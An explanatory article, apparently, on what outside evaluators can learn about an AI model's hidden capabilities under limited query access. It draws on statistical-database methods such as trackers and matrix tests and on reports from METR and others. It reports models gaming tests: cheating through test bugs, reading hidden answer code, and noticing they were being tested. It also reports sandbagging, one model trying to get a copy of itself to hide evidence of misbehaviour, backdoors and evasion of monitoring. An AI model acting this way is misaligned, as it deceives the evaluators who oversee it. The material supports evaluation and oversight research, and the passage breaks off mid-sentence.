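# What audits limited to approved questions can and cannot reveal about an AI model's hidden capabilities

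## Secret data, permitted questions and the evaluator's position

In a restricted-query audit, an outside evaluator may ask only agreed kinds of questions about an AI model and sees only the answers. The developer, the company that holds the model, usually decides which questions to allow. Suppose a developer has run a new model on 200 computer-security tasks. The evaluator may ask how many tasks the model solved in any group of twenty or more, but may not ask about an individual task. Task 57 matters most because solving it means breaking out of the sealed environment where the developer tests its models. The evaluator asks how many of tasks 41 to 61 the model solved, and the answer is 13. The evaluator then asks the same question with task 57 left out, and the answer is 12. Both questions are allowed, and because both answers are true, the evaluator now knows that the model solved task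 57.

The developer could have prevented this by refusing the second question, which would have left the evaluator with one total and a refusal whose meaning was unclear. It could also have rounded to the nearest ten, making both totals 10, or added a random number to each total, making a difference of one nearly meaningless. Statistical offices have long used all three methods to protect the people in their files, and since the 1970s computer scientists have worked out how much protection they give.

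### Statistical databases

*Security-Control Methods for Statistical Databases* (Adam and Wortmann, 1989) defines a statistical database as a system from which users can retrieve only aggregate statistics, such as counts and averages, about subsets of its entries. Other users may have fuller access to the same files. In a hospital, for example, a physician can read a patient's whole record, while a visiting researcher gets only totals.

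Laws often require this restriction. The US statute quoted in *Disclosure Avoidance Techniques Used for the 1960 Through 2010 Census* forbids the Census Bureau to publish anything from which a reader could identify the data of a particular person or business, and it lets only sworn staff examine individual reports. But the Bureau's purpose is to publish, and removing names is not enough to prevent identification. In 1963, according to an account that Adam and Wortmann reprint, the Bureau gave the American Medical Association statistics on 188 doctors in Illinois. It had divided the doctors into more than two dozen categories, and further by specialty and area, so finely that a reader could identify individuals.

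Subtraction can also reveal one person's data, even when every published group is large. Denning and Schlörer (1983), in *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases*, give the example of an engineering department with one female professor. Anyone who knows the total salary of all the professors and the total salary of the men can work out hers. Dobkin, Jones and Lipton, in *Secure Databases*, describe the general danger that a user will infer new information from the answers to a series of questions.

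Adam and Wortmann distinguish two degrees of success for such a user, exact disclosure and partial disclosure. In their example, the user knows that Mr. X is 42 years old and works for a certain company. The user asks how many men fit that description and gets 1, so the description identifies Mr. X. The user then adds a diagnosis to the description and asks again. If the count is still 1, the user learns that Mr. X has the diagnosis, which is exact disclosure. A count of 0 rules that diagnosis out, which is partial disclosure, as is any answer that narrows the range of possible values without fixing one. Statistical disclosure control generally refers to methods that let a data holder publish statistics while limiting both kinds of disclosure. Adam and Wortmann use the term more strictly, for a system that gives users an estimate of the figure they want but makes them collect a large number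 of independent answers before the estimate becomes precise.

The methods fall into three families, officially defined in the US Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), an order that binds the Census Bureau. The order's term for withholding values is "suppression", which means leaving cells blank in a published table or refusing some of the questions put to a database, for instance because the group is too small. Denning and Schlörer point out that a size rule must also block questions about groups that include nearly everyone, since subtracting the total for everyone but one person from the total for everyone gives that person's value.

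Coarsening still returns an answer but removes detail by rounding, merging categories or giving a range. In Denning and Schlörer's example table, a true count of 38 becomes 40 when rounded to the nearest five, or "35 to 39" when given as a range.

Noise infusion means randomly altering either the records before the holder computes an answer or the true answer afterward. With enough noise of the right kind, and a cap on how much any one person can affect a total, the holder can offer differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that the released answers barely depend on any single record.

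Each of these methods makes data less useful to honest users in a different way, and the Census Bureau has changed its mind about which loss is smallest. It stopped publishing small-area data in 1930, according to its *Disclosure Avoidance* page, and relied on suppressing and merging cells from 1950 to 1980. It turned to noise in 1990 because users were frustrated by how many tables and cells the suppression rules hid. Noise then brought complaints about accuracy, and the Commerce order of June 2026 forbids it for new products. Coarsening is now the preferred method and suppression the last resort. The Bureau acknowledges in *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) that these two methods can reduce what it publishes about small areas and small groups. In *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* (2026), the privacy researcher Desfontaines expects that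 without noise, future releases will be either useless compared with past ones or very unsafe.

### The evaluator in the snooper's place

Database research mostly aims to protect the people in the records. Adam and Wortmann call a user who tries to extract confidential data a "snooper", and the administrator is the guardian. An evaluator who works out the result of task 57 from two totals is doing what the snooper does. The word "auditor" can mislead here, because in the set-up that Shmatikov presents to students in *Query Auditing*, the auditor guards the data. It checks whether the answer to a new question, combined with all the earlier answers, would reveal something forbidden, and then answers or denies the question. "Evaluator" is therefore the safer word for the outside party in an AI audit, and "gatekeeper" for whoever decides which questions may be answered.

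| | Statistical database | Restricted-query audit |
|---|---|---|
| The secret | One person's record | One test result, or what the model can do |
| The party that asks | Snooper | Evaluator |
| The party that holds the secret | Database administrator | Developer |
| Combining permitted answers | An attack | A tool of the audit |
| Refusing, coarsening, adding noise | Protection of individuals | Protection of trade secrets, or a way to mask a capability |
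| The outcome to avoid | The asker learns too much | The asker learns too little |

A method that can extract a person's salary from totals can also extract a model's test result from totals. Doing this on a large scale is called reconstruction, which means working back from aggregate answers (totals, averages or counts released in place of single results) to the results behind them. Likewise, a proof that no snooper can learn a record under certain rules also shows that no evaluator can learn a test result under those rules. Database researchers noticed that a refusal to answer can itself reveal information. They therefore designed the simulatable refusal, which the data's guardian decides using only what the asker already knows, so that it reveals nothing new. An evaluator who receives a refusal wants to know whether it was simulatable, because if it wasn't, it may reveal something about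 the hidden results.

A developer can have good reasons to restrict an evaluator's questions. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that an evaluator who sees the probabilities a model assigns to its possible next words may be able to reverse-engineer the model's size and architecture, which competitors would like to know. A rounded score may protect a design secret or hide a dangerous result, and the evaluator can't tell which from the score alone. As in census data, coarsening or suppressing results obscures small groups the most, and a dangerous capability may well show up in only a handful of tests.

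### Four kinds of question

Real audits combine different kinds of questions. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) reports that it received written answers to a questionnaire and access through a programming interface to both the final model and a "railfree" version. OpenAI also shared scores from other benchmarks.

The questionnaire belongs to the first kind, factual questions to the developer, such as how the model was trained and what internal tests found. For the earlier model GPT-5, OpenAI filled in what METR's *Progress Report* (2025) calls an assurance checklist, and the answers made METR more confident that its own measurements were not misleading. Such answers can strengthen an evaluation considerably, but only as far as the developer can be trusted. Charnock and colleagues describe the information evaluators receive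 about models as limited and often unverifiable.

Requests for aggregate scores most closely resemble queries to a statistical database. A benchmark score is an average over many items, and the developer holds the individual results. How much the evaluator can learn depends on whether it may choose the groups of items, as in the task 57 case, or must accept the totals the developer offers.

An evaluator with black-box access can send prompts to the model and read its outputs, sometimes including its written reasoning, but cannot look inside it. Charnock and colleagues contrast this with grey-box access, which gives a limited view of the internals, and white-box access, which gives a full view and allows the evaluator to train the model further. A model may show some behaviour only in response to a trigger (a particular input or condition). An evaluator who never happens on the trigger will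 see nothing unusual, even though prompting seems to be the freest kind of question because the evaluator chooses the wording.

The remaining kind is the approved computation. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a workflow built by the nonprofit OpenMined. A researcher proposes a question, usually as code. Once the system's owner approves it, the code runs on the owner's secret material, and only the answer goes back to the researcher. The video platform Dailymotion let outside researchers test in this way whether its recommendations favoured suggestive videos, and the researchers found no disproportionate boost. EleutherAI and OpenMined have shown that outsiders can query a secret training dataset in a similar way.

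In the most ambitious trial with an AI model, the UK AI Safety Institute and the developer Anthropic used a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer, to run the institute's test questions on a model Anthropic supplied. The enclave issued certificates that it had run only the code both sides had approved. Attestation is the term for such technical proof that a stated computation ran on a stated model. The run took under two hours, but it used GPT-2, an old public model, and a public set of biology questions, so it tested the procedure rather than a model thought to be dangerous. Beers and Toner expect that the largest models will need significant engineering work. The code in the trial only put questions to the model, but in principle the same arrangement could run computations on a model's internals, such as its weights (the numbers fixed in training) or its activations (the values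 it computes while handling an input).

Developers mostly decide how much access an evaluator gets. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside evaluators often get only black-box access, at the developer's discretion, and that access to model internals, training data and internal test results is "currently highly limited".

### Who or what does the hiding

A hidden capability is something the model can do that the evaluator doesn't see. The developer is the most obvious party that might hide one. It can decline to answer, swap the model under test for another, or use truthful masking, which means answering every question truthfully in a way that leaves the asker with a wrong picture or none. It can also limit what the evaluator tells the public. METR saw extensive internal evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic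 then redacted most of what METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that material had been redacted. Readers of the assessment are also in the position of askers, with less evidence than METR had.

A model can conceal information without the developer's knowledge. Sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test, can come from the model itself or be arranged by the developer. In the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, METR saw the model reason about its test environment, and OpenAI reported incidents in which the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR took some comfort from how openly the model misbehaved. It said it could become more worried if a later model appeared to misbehave much less, since that model might have learned to evade detection.

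Sometimes the list of questions is bad even though nobody is hiding anything. An evaluator who asks only about biology and chemistry learns nothing about computer security. Time limits have a similar effect. Charnock and colleagues report that two outside evaluators had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The developer can also shape the list, with or without bad intent. The UK government's case study *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft* warns that a company that builds its own audit interface can choose which types of audit the interface supports and then turn down anything else because of the cost.

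Distinguishing these sources is useful because a remedy for one may not address another. Attestation can show that the developer did not swap the model, but it does not help if the right model underperforms on purpose. Further training may bring a sandbagging model up to its real level, but only on tasks that someone thought to include.

### A salary has a value; a capability has to be brought out

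A hidden capability differs from a secret entry in a database. The professor's salary is a definite number before anyone asks about it, and every true total narrows the possibilities. A capability, in the sense that matters for safety, is what a model can do when somebody competent tries hard to make it do it, so the tester's effort is part of the measurement. That effort, called elicitation, uses prompts, tools or further training to bring out the model's best performance. Elicitation matters more than it used to. OpenAI, in a post on third-party evaluations, recalls that many earlier tests put a question to a chatbot and judged the reply, whereas current models use tools and keep track of information over many steps. Results now depend on the tools and working environment the tester supplied. The developer's safeguards affect results too, and Charnock and colleagues warn that those on a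 released model can obscure how much it can do.

Unlike a salary, a capability estimate can change depending on how the evaluator scores the same attempts. METR estimated how long a software task, in hours of skilled human work, GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half of the time. The model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the tests or using forbidden strategies. When METR counted cheating as failure, the estimate was about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40. When it excluded the cheating attempts, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, and when it counted them as successes, the estimate rose above 270 hours. METR regarded none of these figures as a robust measurement.

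If both totals had been 12, the evaluator would have known only that the model failed task 57 in the developer's run, with the developer's prompts, tools and time limit. The model might have solved it with better prompts, better tools or more time. The evaluator actually found a difference of one, which is stronger evidence, because a model that has solved a task once is able to solve it. But the evaluator would still want to see how the model solved it. In one of METR's tasks, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol accessed hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

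## Agreeing on what the evaluator may ask

An evaluator who wants to retry a task with better tools, or to read how the model solved it, needs the developer's permission. The two sides settle such terms before the audit begins. Charnock and colleagues divide them into access to the model, information about it, and time. The agreement limits what the evaluator can learn, just as a list of permitted queries limits what a user can learn from a database. The evaluator can later combine the answers in clever ways, but cannot recover anything that the permitted questions don't bear on.

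The evaluator usually has less bargaining power than the developer. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, evaluations typically run under confidential, ad hoc contracts, and evaluators depend on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding. The contract may also let the developer review what the evaluator publishes, as OpenAI did with METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR reduces its dependence on developers by taking no payment for its evaluations, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It does accept model access and tokens, the units developers use to measure model usage, from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

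### The case against prompting alone

In 2024 the MIT researcher Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that evaluators with only black-box access, who can send inputs and read outputs, cannot assess a model rigorously. Casper also co-wrote the 2026 paper by Charnock and colleagues, which builds on that argument. Nobody can try more than a tiny share of the possible prompts, so a black-box result depends heavily on the techniques the evaluator uses. Black-box methods had also proved unreliable at finding jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) and backdoors (triggers planted in a model). Fine-tuning (further training on chosen data) can bring out behaviour that prompting misses, so an evaluator who is allowed to fine-tune gets a better estimate of the most the model can do.

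Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, compare black-box testing to doing biology without a microscope. They also identify the access that different tests need. An evaluator can attack a model with prompts designed to break its safeguards without seeing its internals, but needs at least grey-box access to look for a backdoor in its gradients, which measure how sharply its output responds to small changes in the input or the weights.

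Most of the evidence for giving evaluators deeper access comes from models with public weights. Charnock and colleagues report that white-box methods have proved most useful on these models, and that no outside evaluator had yet tried them on a closed model. It is therefore uncertain how much these methods would add on the largest closed models. Black-box access has also improved, because some evaluators can now read the model's written reasoning, which can help them tell a refusal from a real inability. But the case for deeper access still looks strong for backdoors, which Charnock and colleagues consider very hard to detect from outside, even for an evaluator with the whole training dataset.

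### Three access levels and one loose word

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access. At Access Level 1, the evaluator prompts the model before release. The developer also supplies versions from different points in training, a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, the model's raw reasoning, and a way to switch off the input and output filters. The developer gives only general information about the training data, such as which topics it left out. It also gives only assertions about its internal tests, and these may be as short as yes or no. Charnock and colleagues think this level suits minor updates and low-risk models, and expect it to reveal only obvious problems.

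Access Level 2 adds fine-tuning, control over how the model picks its words, a detailed description of the developer's test methods, and the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. Those probabilities can greatly reduce the number of queries an evaluator needs. Suppose a model gives a certain one-word answer once in 10,000 tries. An evaluator who can only sample needs about 30,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, while one who can see the probability of every possible next word can learn the rate from one query. This method does not work for a long task with tools, where success depends on thousands of words and actions.

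At Access Level 3, the evaluator can see activations and gradients and fine-tune the model toward an objective the evaluator chooses. The developer provides full internal reports, test transcripts and a detailed breakdown of the training data, and gives the evaluator more than 20 business days. This level is meant for models with large jumps in capability, where the decision to release depends on the results.

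The terms of an agreement affect one another. A large collection of internal reports is of little use to an evaluator who has only a week to read it. Access to word probabilities can partly make up for a short deadline, because the evaluator needs fewer samples. Some limits can't be offset this way. For example, without white-box access, a backdoor that only white-box methods would find stays hidden however many documents the developer provides.

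The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a set of commitments for developers who sign it, calls for "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues think "appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art, or more innovative methods, and they match their three levels to these standards. The Code is more specific about time, calling for at least 20 business days for most evaluations. It also requires developers to give outside evaluators the versions with the fewest safeguards, together with their reasoning, for monitoring after release. Charnock and colleagues infer that evaluators should get the same access before release, since the risks and costs are similar. Their argument is sensible, but a developer could dispute it.

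The Code does not specify which depth of access goes with which risk, and following best practice does not guarantee compliance. The lowest standard is also circular, because "best practice" here means what developers already accept as good practice. If developers give evaluators little access, that standard requires little. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, has a similar gap because it calls for access "sufficient" to assess whatever the evaluation is about.

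Even the definite part of the Code goes beyond current practice. Outside evaluators had one week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and METR had three weeks with GPT-5, or about 15 business days. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues could not find a developer that had allowed more than 20 business days.

### What evaluators receive in 2026

*Frontier AI Auditing* reports that at the end of 2025 most evaluators had only the access ordinary users had, while a select few had early or privileged access. METR, one of those few, received two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, along with the questionnaire answers, the model's raw reasoning and a guide to setting up Codex, OpenAI's software for running a model as a coding agent. Under Charnock and colleagues' scheme, all of this model access is black-box. METR wrote that a traditional pre-release evaluation cannot show whether models are merely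 learning to evade monitoring, because evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to find out. METR came closer to that level of access in its October 2026 assessment of Anthropic, for which it saw extensive internal evidence.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how the company gives evaluators guidance on getting the best performance from its models and shares reasoning traces where they need them to look for deception or sandbagging. An agreement also has to cover computing budgets, because a small budget can make a model look less capable even when nobody is hiding anything. The post reports that in a computer-security test by the UK AI Security Institute (the renamed AI Safety Institute), raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising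 at the highest budget. OpenAI recommends that evaluators report such a result as a lower bound.

### Why developers hold back

The most serious concern is theft of the weights, because whoever has them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Charnock and colleagues cite research suggesting that someone with access to activations and gradients could reconstruct parts of a model, perhaps even its weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that at least two leading AI companies have lost research secrets to industrial theft. But this concern is mainly a reason to keep the weights on the developer's servers. Evaluators can still fine-tune a model or examine some of its internals through an interface that doesn't give them the weights.

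Trade secrets are harder to protect. Even a summary of how a company selects its training data is valuable to competitors, and an evaluator who works for several developers may carry know-how from one to another without meaning to. Non-disclosure agreements deter deliberate leaks better than accidental ones. Developers can also limit each evaluator to the information needed for one role, or set up an on-site reading room.

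Some answers are hazardous in themselves. A transcript from a biology test may contain details about particular pathogens, and attackers could follow a record of how an evaluator got past a safeguard. A malicious evaluator could also use a version of the model without refusal training to help with a cyberattack. A developer that withholds such material may be protecting the public as well as itself, so the refusal alone is not a bad sign. Laws also limit access, including export controls on what foreign nationals may see.

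Deeper access also takes staff time and can delay a release. The developer may change the model considerably during a long evaluation, so the findings may no longer apply to the current version.

Charnock and colleagues conclude that developers can probably manage these risks with methods from other industries, and they consider Access Level 2 clearly feasible. Their case for that level is persuasive, since developers have already offered several of its components at various times, including fine-tuning and word probabilities. Their case for Access Level 3 is weaker. Tlaie and Farrell, who also want deeper access, think evaluators should ideally work at the developer's site but consider that unfeasible for now. They also warn that remote evaluations are vulnerable to theft and tampering, including by foreign states.

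### Sending a program to the secret material

Remote approved computation, as in the OpenMined workflow, avoids part of this conflict. The evaluator sends a program to run on the secret material and gets back only output that the owner has reviewed. Tlaie and Farrell call access "de facto white-box" if it lets an evaluator run any process on a model without copying its parameters. Approved computation could come close to this, depending on what the owner approves.

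In the example of the 200 security tasks, the evaluator might submit a program that reads every transcript and counts the runs in which the model opened a connection to a machine outside the test environment. The developer checks that the program does nothing else. The evaluator receives only the count, a number between 0 and 200, and never sees a transcript, so the attack methods in the transcripts stay with the developer. With ordinary access to totals, the evaluator could have asked only how many tasks the model solved.

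However, a program finds only what its author thought to look for. A person reading the same transcripts might notice that the model had tampered with the log files, which the program would miss. Approval also leaves the developer in charge of the questions. A developer that approves the program and the form of the answer in advance ("a whole number, released whatever it is") cannot release only the answers it likes, whereas one that reviews each output with no fixed rule can release a 0 and withhold a 9.

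Code review also creates a problem for the evaluator, because a developer that knows the questions can train its model on them. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore recommends test environments in which the developer cannot observe the tests. A secure enclave could in principle satisfy both sides by letting the developer approve the program that asks the questions without seeing the questions. The GPT-2 trial was only a first step toward this. Charnock and colleagues add that enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time, and that such tools must become more efficient before developers can rely on them for very large computations.

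### What OpenAI vouched for in the GPT-5 evaluation

Asking the developer factual questions requires no special technology, and METR's evaluation of GPT-5 shows how much an evaluation can depend on such questions. METR spent three weeks evaluating the version of the model that reasons before it answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that METR tentatively concluded the model was unlikely to make AI researchers more than ten times faster. METR also thought the model was unlikely to be able to mislead researchers strategically about its capabilities, sabotage AI development, or sustain itself as a "rogue" copy outside human control. It expected these conclusions to hold after another improvement no larger than the step from o3, OpenAI's previous reasoning model, to GPT-5.

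METR's main measurement was that GPT-5 could complete, half of the time, software tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours and 15 minutes (95% confidence interval: 65 minutes to 4.5 hours). The figure for o3 was 1 hour and 30 minutes. METR also identified at least seven tasks that GPT-5 never completed, and was confident that these failures reflected real limits. It used an automated monitor to check the reasoning from 789 runs and found no clear evidence of sandbagging. People who read some of the reasoning found that GPT-5 sometimes recognised that it was being tested and even changed its approach. In one run it correctly identified METR's exact test environment.

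These results fit a model of modest ability, but they would also fit a more capable model that did not show everything. To narrow that gap, METR's assurance checklist covered three assumptions, and the system card summarises examples of OpenAI's answers:

- **Training gave the model no incentive to mislead METR.** OpenAI stated that it had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities, and that it had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning.
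- **The model was not far better than its predecessors at sandbagging or sabotage.** OpenAI stated that METR's measurements matched the trend expected from the growth in training compute. It saw no particular reason why the model's reasoning would be harder to monitor than METR would assume.
- **OpenAI's own evidence agreed with METR's.** OpenAI stated that it knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's core results, and of no elicitation techniques or internal tools that would drastically improve performance.

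Each answer supports a specific piece of METR's evidence. If OpenAI had trained the model to keep suspicious thoughts out of its reasoning, the clean result from 789 runs would mean little. If OpenAI's engineers had tools that made the model far more capable, the figure of 2 hours and 15 minutes would mainly reflect METR's set-up. Because of this background information, METR reported being much more confident in its conclusions than in previous pre-release evaluations.

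METR had little means of checking the answers. An evaluator cannot learn by prompting a model what pressures its developer applied in training or what unpublished tools the developer owns. The system card mentions no independent check. METR received a similar list for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which it evaluated later that year, and said that it had not independently verified the statements and had assumed for its assessment that they were true. Unverified answers still have some value, because a developer that puts a falsehood in writing risks contradiction by its own staff, a risk it would avoid by staying silent. But they offer little protection if the developer is willing to take that risk or has not looked for evidence, since OpenAI could truthfully report "no known evidence" whether or not it had searched.

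The wording of the developer's answer also matters. For GPT-5, OpenAI stated that it knew of no technique that would drastically improve performance. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it stated that it had shared any such technique with METR, which is more useful because an evaluator can try out whatever the developer has shared. METR's list of assumptions for that model had also grown to five, including that the model had no unexpectedly easy opportunities to sabotage safety work or evidence gathering at OpenAI.

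METR did not consider its GPT-5 methods good enough for much stronger models. It had taken no rigorous countermeasures against sandbagging, and it thought a sufficiently capable model could have deliberately undermined the tests. As models approach dangerous levels, it expects to need fine-tuning for stronger elicitation, which requires at least Access Level 2. It also pointed out that access came late. The risks it studied could arise from use inside OpenAI or from theft of the weights, so the best time to act on any serious danger it found would already have passed.

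### Levels of assurance and the American pledges

Access levels describe what an evaluator may do, while the AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* grade how much others can rely on the evaluator's conclusion. The cost estimates are very rough.

| Assurance level | Duration | Typical access | Estimated cost | What can still escape notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access, written statements, some interviews | $300,000 to $600,000 | Capabilities that need sophisticated elicitation; any intentional concealment |
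| 2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access, samples of training and test logs, internal documents, wider interviews | About $1 million or more | Problems outside the samples; undisclosed training runs; long-running concealment |
| 3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
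| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Completely new methods of evasion |

The two schemes do not line up exactly, because assurance level 1 includes the model's raw scores for possible next words, which Charnock and colleagues count as grey-box access. METR's GPT-5 evaluation resembles level 1, since METR tested the model for three weeks and relied on the developer's statements. Level 1 is poorly suited to finding hidden capabilities because it misses the things a developer or a model would hide. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, the paper estimated that levels 3 and 4 might become feasible in early and late 2027, respectively, if significant investment began soon.

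In the United States, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by December 31, 2026, in the White House wording reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also aim to have independent committees of their boards review compliance by the end of January 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. The companies have not publicly committed to a level of access, and none of the dated commitments specifies what an auditor may see or ask, so under this wording a company could keep its promise with an audit at assurance level 1 or below.

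### Which claims each kind of access can support

| Access | Claims it can support | What remains unknown or taken on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Written answers from the developer | What the developer is prepared to state about training, internal tests and known elicitation methods | Whether the answers are true and complete, and how hard the developer looked |
| Totals from the developer's tests | How the model did in those runs; sometimes a single result, by subtraction | What the model could do with better prompts, better tools or more time |
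| Prompting the released product | That the product, with its safeguards, can do what the evaluator saw it do | What the safeguards block; any danger before release |
| Black-box access before release, with safeguards off and reasoning visible | That the model can do at least this much; that these methods found nothing more in the time allowed | Rare triggers, capabilities that need fine-tuning, skilful sandbagging |
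| Grey-box access | A better estimate of the most the model can do; exact probabilities for short answers | Behaviour that neither fine-tuning nor a partial view of the internals brings out |
| White-box access | The best available estimate of the model's limits; evidence from its internals of backdoors or sandbagging | How well the methods work on the largest closed models; anything about models the evaluator was not given |
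| Approved remote computation | Whatever the approved program computes, possibly from internals the evaluator never sees | Anything the program does not look for; without attestation, whether it ran on the right model |
| Continuing access to logs, computing records and staff | That the developer has no large undisclosed training runs; that its practice matches its stated policy | Deception that reaches into the records themselves |

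## Working out which results the approved questions determine

In the task 57 example, the evaluator subtracted one permitted total from another and learned a single result. Such combinations are harder to spot among dozens of totals over overlapping groups, but the evaluator can find all of them with linear algebra. The totals must be exact, and the evaluator must know which tasks each one covers. Rounded, noisy or false totals require other methods.

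### The matrix test

The hidden results form a list of numbers x, with one entry for each task or family of tasks. Each approved question becomes a row of 1s and 0s, with a 1 for every entry it covers, and the rows together form a matrix Q. The evaluator wants to know c·x, a weighted sum of the hidden results, where c is the list of chosen weights. For a single result, c has a 1 in that result's position and 0s elsewhere, and for the difference between two scores, it has a 1 for the first, a −1 for the second, and 0s elsewhere.

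The answers determine c·x exactly when the evaluator can produce c by multiplying the rows of Q by numbers and adding the results. Multiplying the answers by the same numbers and adding them then gives c·x. If c can't be produced this way, some change to the hidden results would alter c·x without changing any answer. This second case assumes that the hidden results could be any numbers. Known limits, such as a minimum score of zero, can only add to what the evaluator learns.

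*Auditing and Inference Control in Statistical Databases* (Chin and Ozsoyoglu, 1982) presents a method of this kind for the party guarding the data. As *Auditing Interval-Based Inference* (Li, Wang and colleagues) explains, the guard keeps a matrix of all the questions answered so far and simplifies it by adding and subtracting rows. If a row ends up with only one nonzero entry, the answers have exposed that record. For m questions about n records, the time grows at most in proportion to m × n². Fifty questions about 200 tasks would take on the order of two million simple steps, which a laptop finishes in well under a second.

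### Four families and four totals

Suppose a developer has tested a model on four families of ten security tasks each: reverse engineering (A), web attacks (B), cryptography (C) and escapes from a sealed test environment (D). The developer will release a total only if it covers at least three families. The evaluator asks for the total for every group of three families.

| Question | A | B | C | D | Answer |
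|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 13 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 20 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 15 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 18 |

The four answers add up to 66. Each family appears in three of the questions, so the scores add up to a third of that, or 22. Subtracting each answer from 22 gives the score of the family the question left out: 9 for D, 2 for C, 7 for B and 4 for A. In terms of the matrix, the row for D alone (0, 0, 0, 1) equals one third of the sum of rows 2, 3 and 4, minus two thirds of row 1.

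The evaluator could have found D's score with only two questions, by asking for the total of all four families and subtracting the first answer. If the developer allows only groups of three, the evaluator needs four questions to learn any family's score. Dobkin and colleagues use the same four sums as an example and note that fewer would not be enough.

The matrix also shows what a list of questions leaves out. Suppose no question covers a fifth family, attacks on industrial control systems. Its column contains only zeros, so its score could be anything from 0 to 10, and no arithmetic on the other totals can narrow that range. The evaluator might still estimate the score from related abilities, but that is a statistical guess.

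A less obvious failure occurs when two families always appear together. Suppose the developer treats cryptography and escapes as one category. The evaluator can then ask for A + C + D (15), B + C + D (18), and the total of all four (22). These answers give A = 4 and B = 7, but only the sum C + D = 11 for the other two families. The columns for C and D are identical, so raising one score and lowering the other by the same amount changes no answer. The audit therefore can't distinguish a model that manages nine of the ten escapes from one that manages two and solves nine cryptography tasks.

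### Minimum group sizes and trackers

Requiring each question to cover at least three families did not protect any family's score. Larger collections of tasks allow a larger minimum group size, usually with a matching maximum so that an auditor can't find a small group's result by subtracting a large group's result from the total. With 200 tasks and a minimum of 20, the developer would answer only questions about groups of 20 to 180 tasks. Denning, Denning and Schwartz showed in *The Tracker* (1979) that such limits almost always fail.

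A tracker is a permitted group that the asker uses to pad a forbidden group until it is large enough to ask about. A general tracker works for every forbidden group. If there are n records and the minimum group size is k, any group of between 2k and n − 2k records is a general tracker, so here any group of 40 to 160 tasks works.

Suppose that tasks 57, 112 and 140 all involve escaping from the test environment, and the evaluator wants to know how many of the three the model solved. The evaluator chooses the odd-numbered tasks as the tracker and asks four permitted questions:

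- How many odd-numbered tasks did the model solve? 61.
- How many even-numbered tasks? 48.
- How many odd-numbered tasks, together with 112 and 140? 62.
- How many even-numbered tasks, together with 57? 49.

The first two answers show that the model solved 109 of the 200 tasks. The last two groups together include every task, and only the three escape tasks are in both. The model solved 62 tasks in one group and 49 in the other, so it solved 62 + 49 − 109 = 2 of the three escape tasks.

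In the example in *The Tracker*, a college has twelve staff and students, and the men serve as the tracker for one woman's salary. The men's salaries plus hers total $119,000, all the women's salaries total $90,000, and everyone's total $194,000. Her salary is therefore $119,000 + $90,000 − $194,000, or $15,000.

Trackers are also easy to find. Denning and colleagues prove that one must exist if the database has at least 4k records that fall into at least 2k + 1 distinguishable classes. For the 200 tasks, that means 41 classes, which the evaluator could form from descriptions such as topic, length and difficulty. They also cite a calculation that often more than 99% of the possible groups are trackers if all the values of each description are equally common, so an asker can find one by guessing. The developer can rule out general trackers by raising the minimum above a quarter of the records,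 which is 50 tasks here. But a pair of groups can still serve as a tracker until the minimum passes a third of the records, and by then the developer is refusing most useful questions.

A developer that gives exact totals for any group of tasks the evaluator chooses has therefore, in effect, agreed to disclose every result. To avoid this, the developer can divide the tasks into fixed blocks and answer only about whole blocks. Denning and colleagues observe that clever questions can then isolate at most a block, never a single record. This arrangement hid the escape score behind the cryptography score. An evaluator who has to accept fixed blocks should negotiate their boundaries, since a block of only escape tasks would reveal how many of them the model solved.

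### Limits on overlap

Trackers depend on groups that share most of their members, so a developer could instead limit how many tasks any two questions have in common. Dobkin and colleagues calculated how much this slows the asker down. Suppose that every total covers exactly k items, that no two questions share more than r items, and that the asker already knows l of the results. Finding out one more result then takes at least

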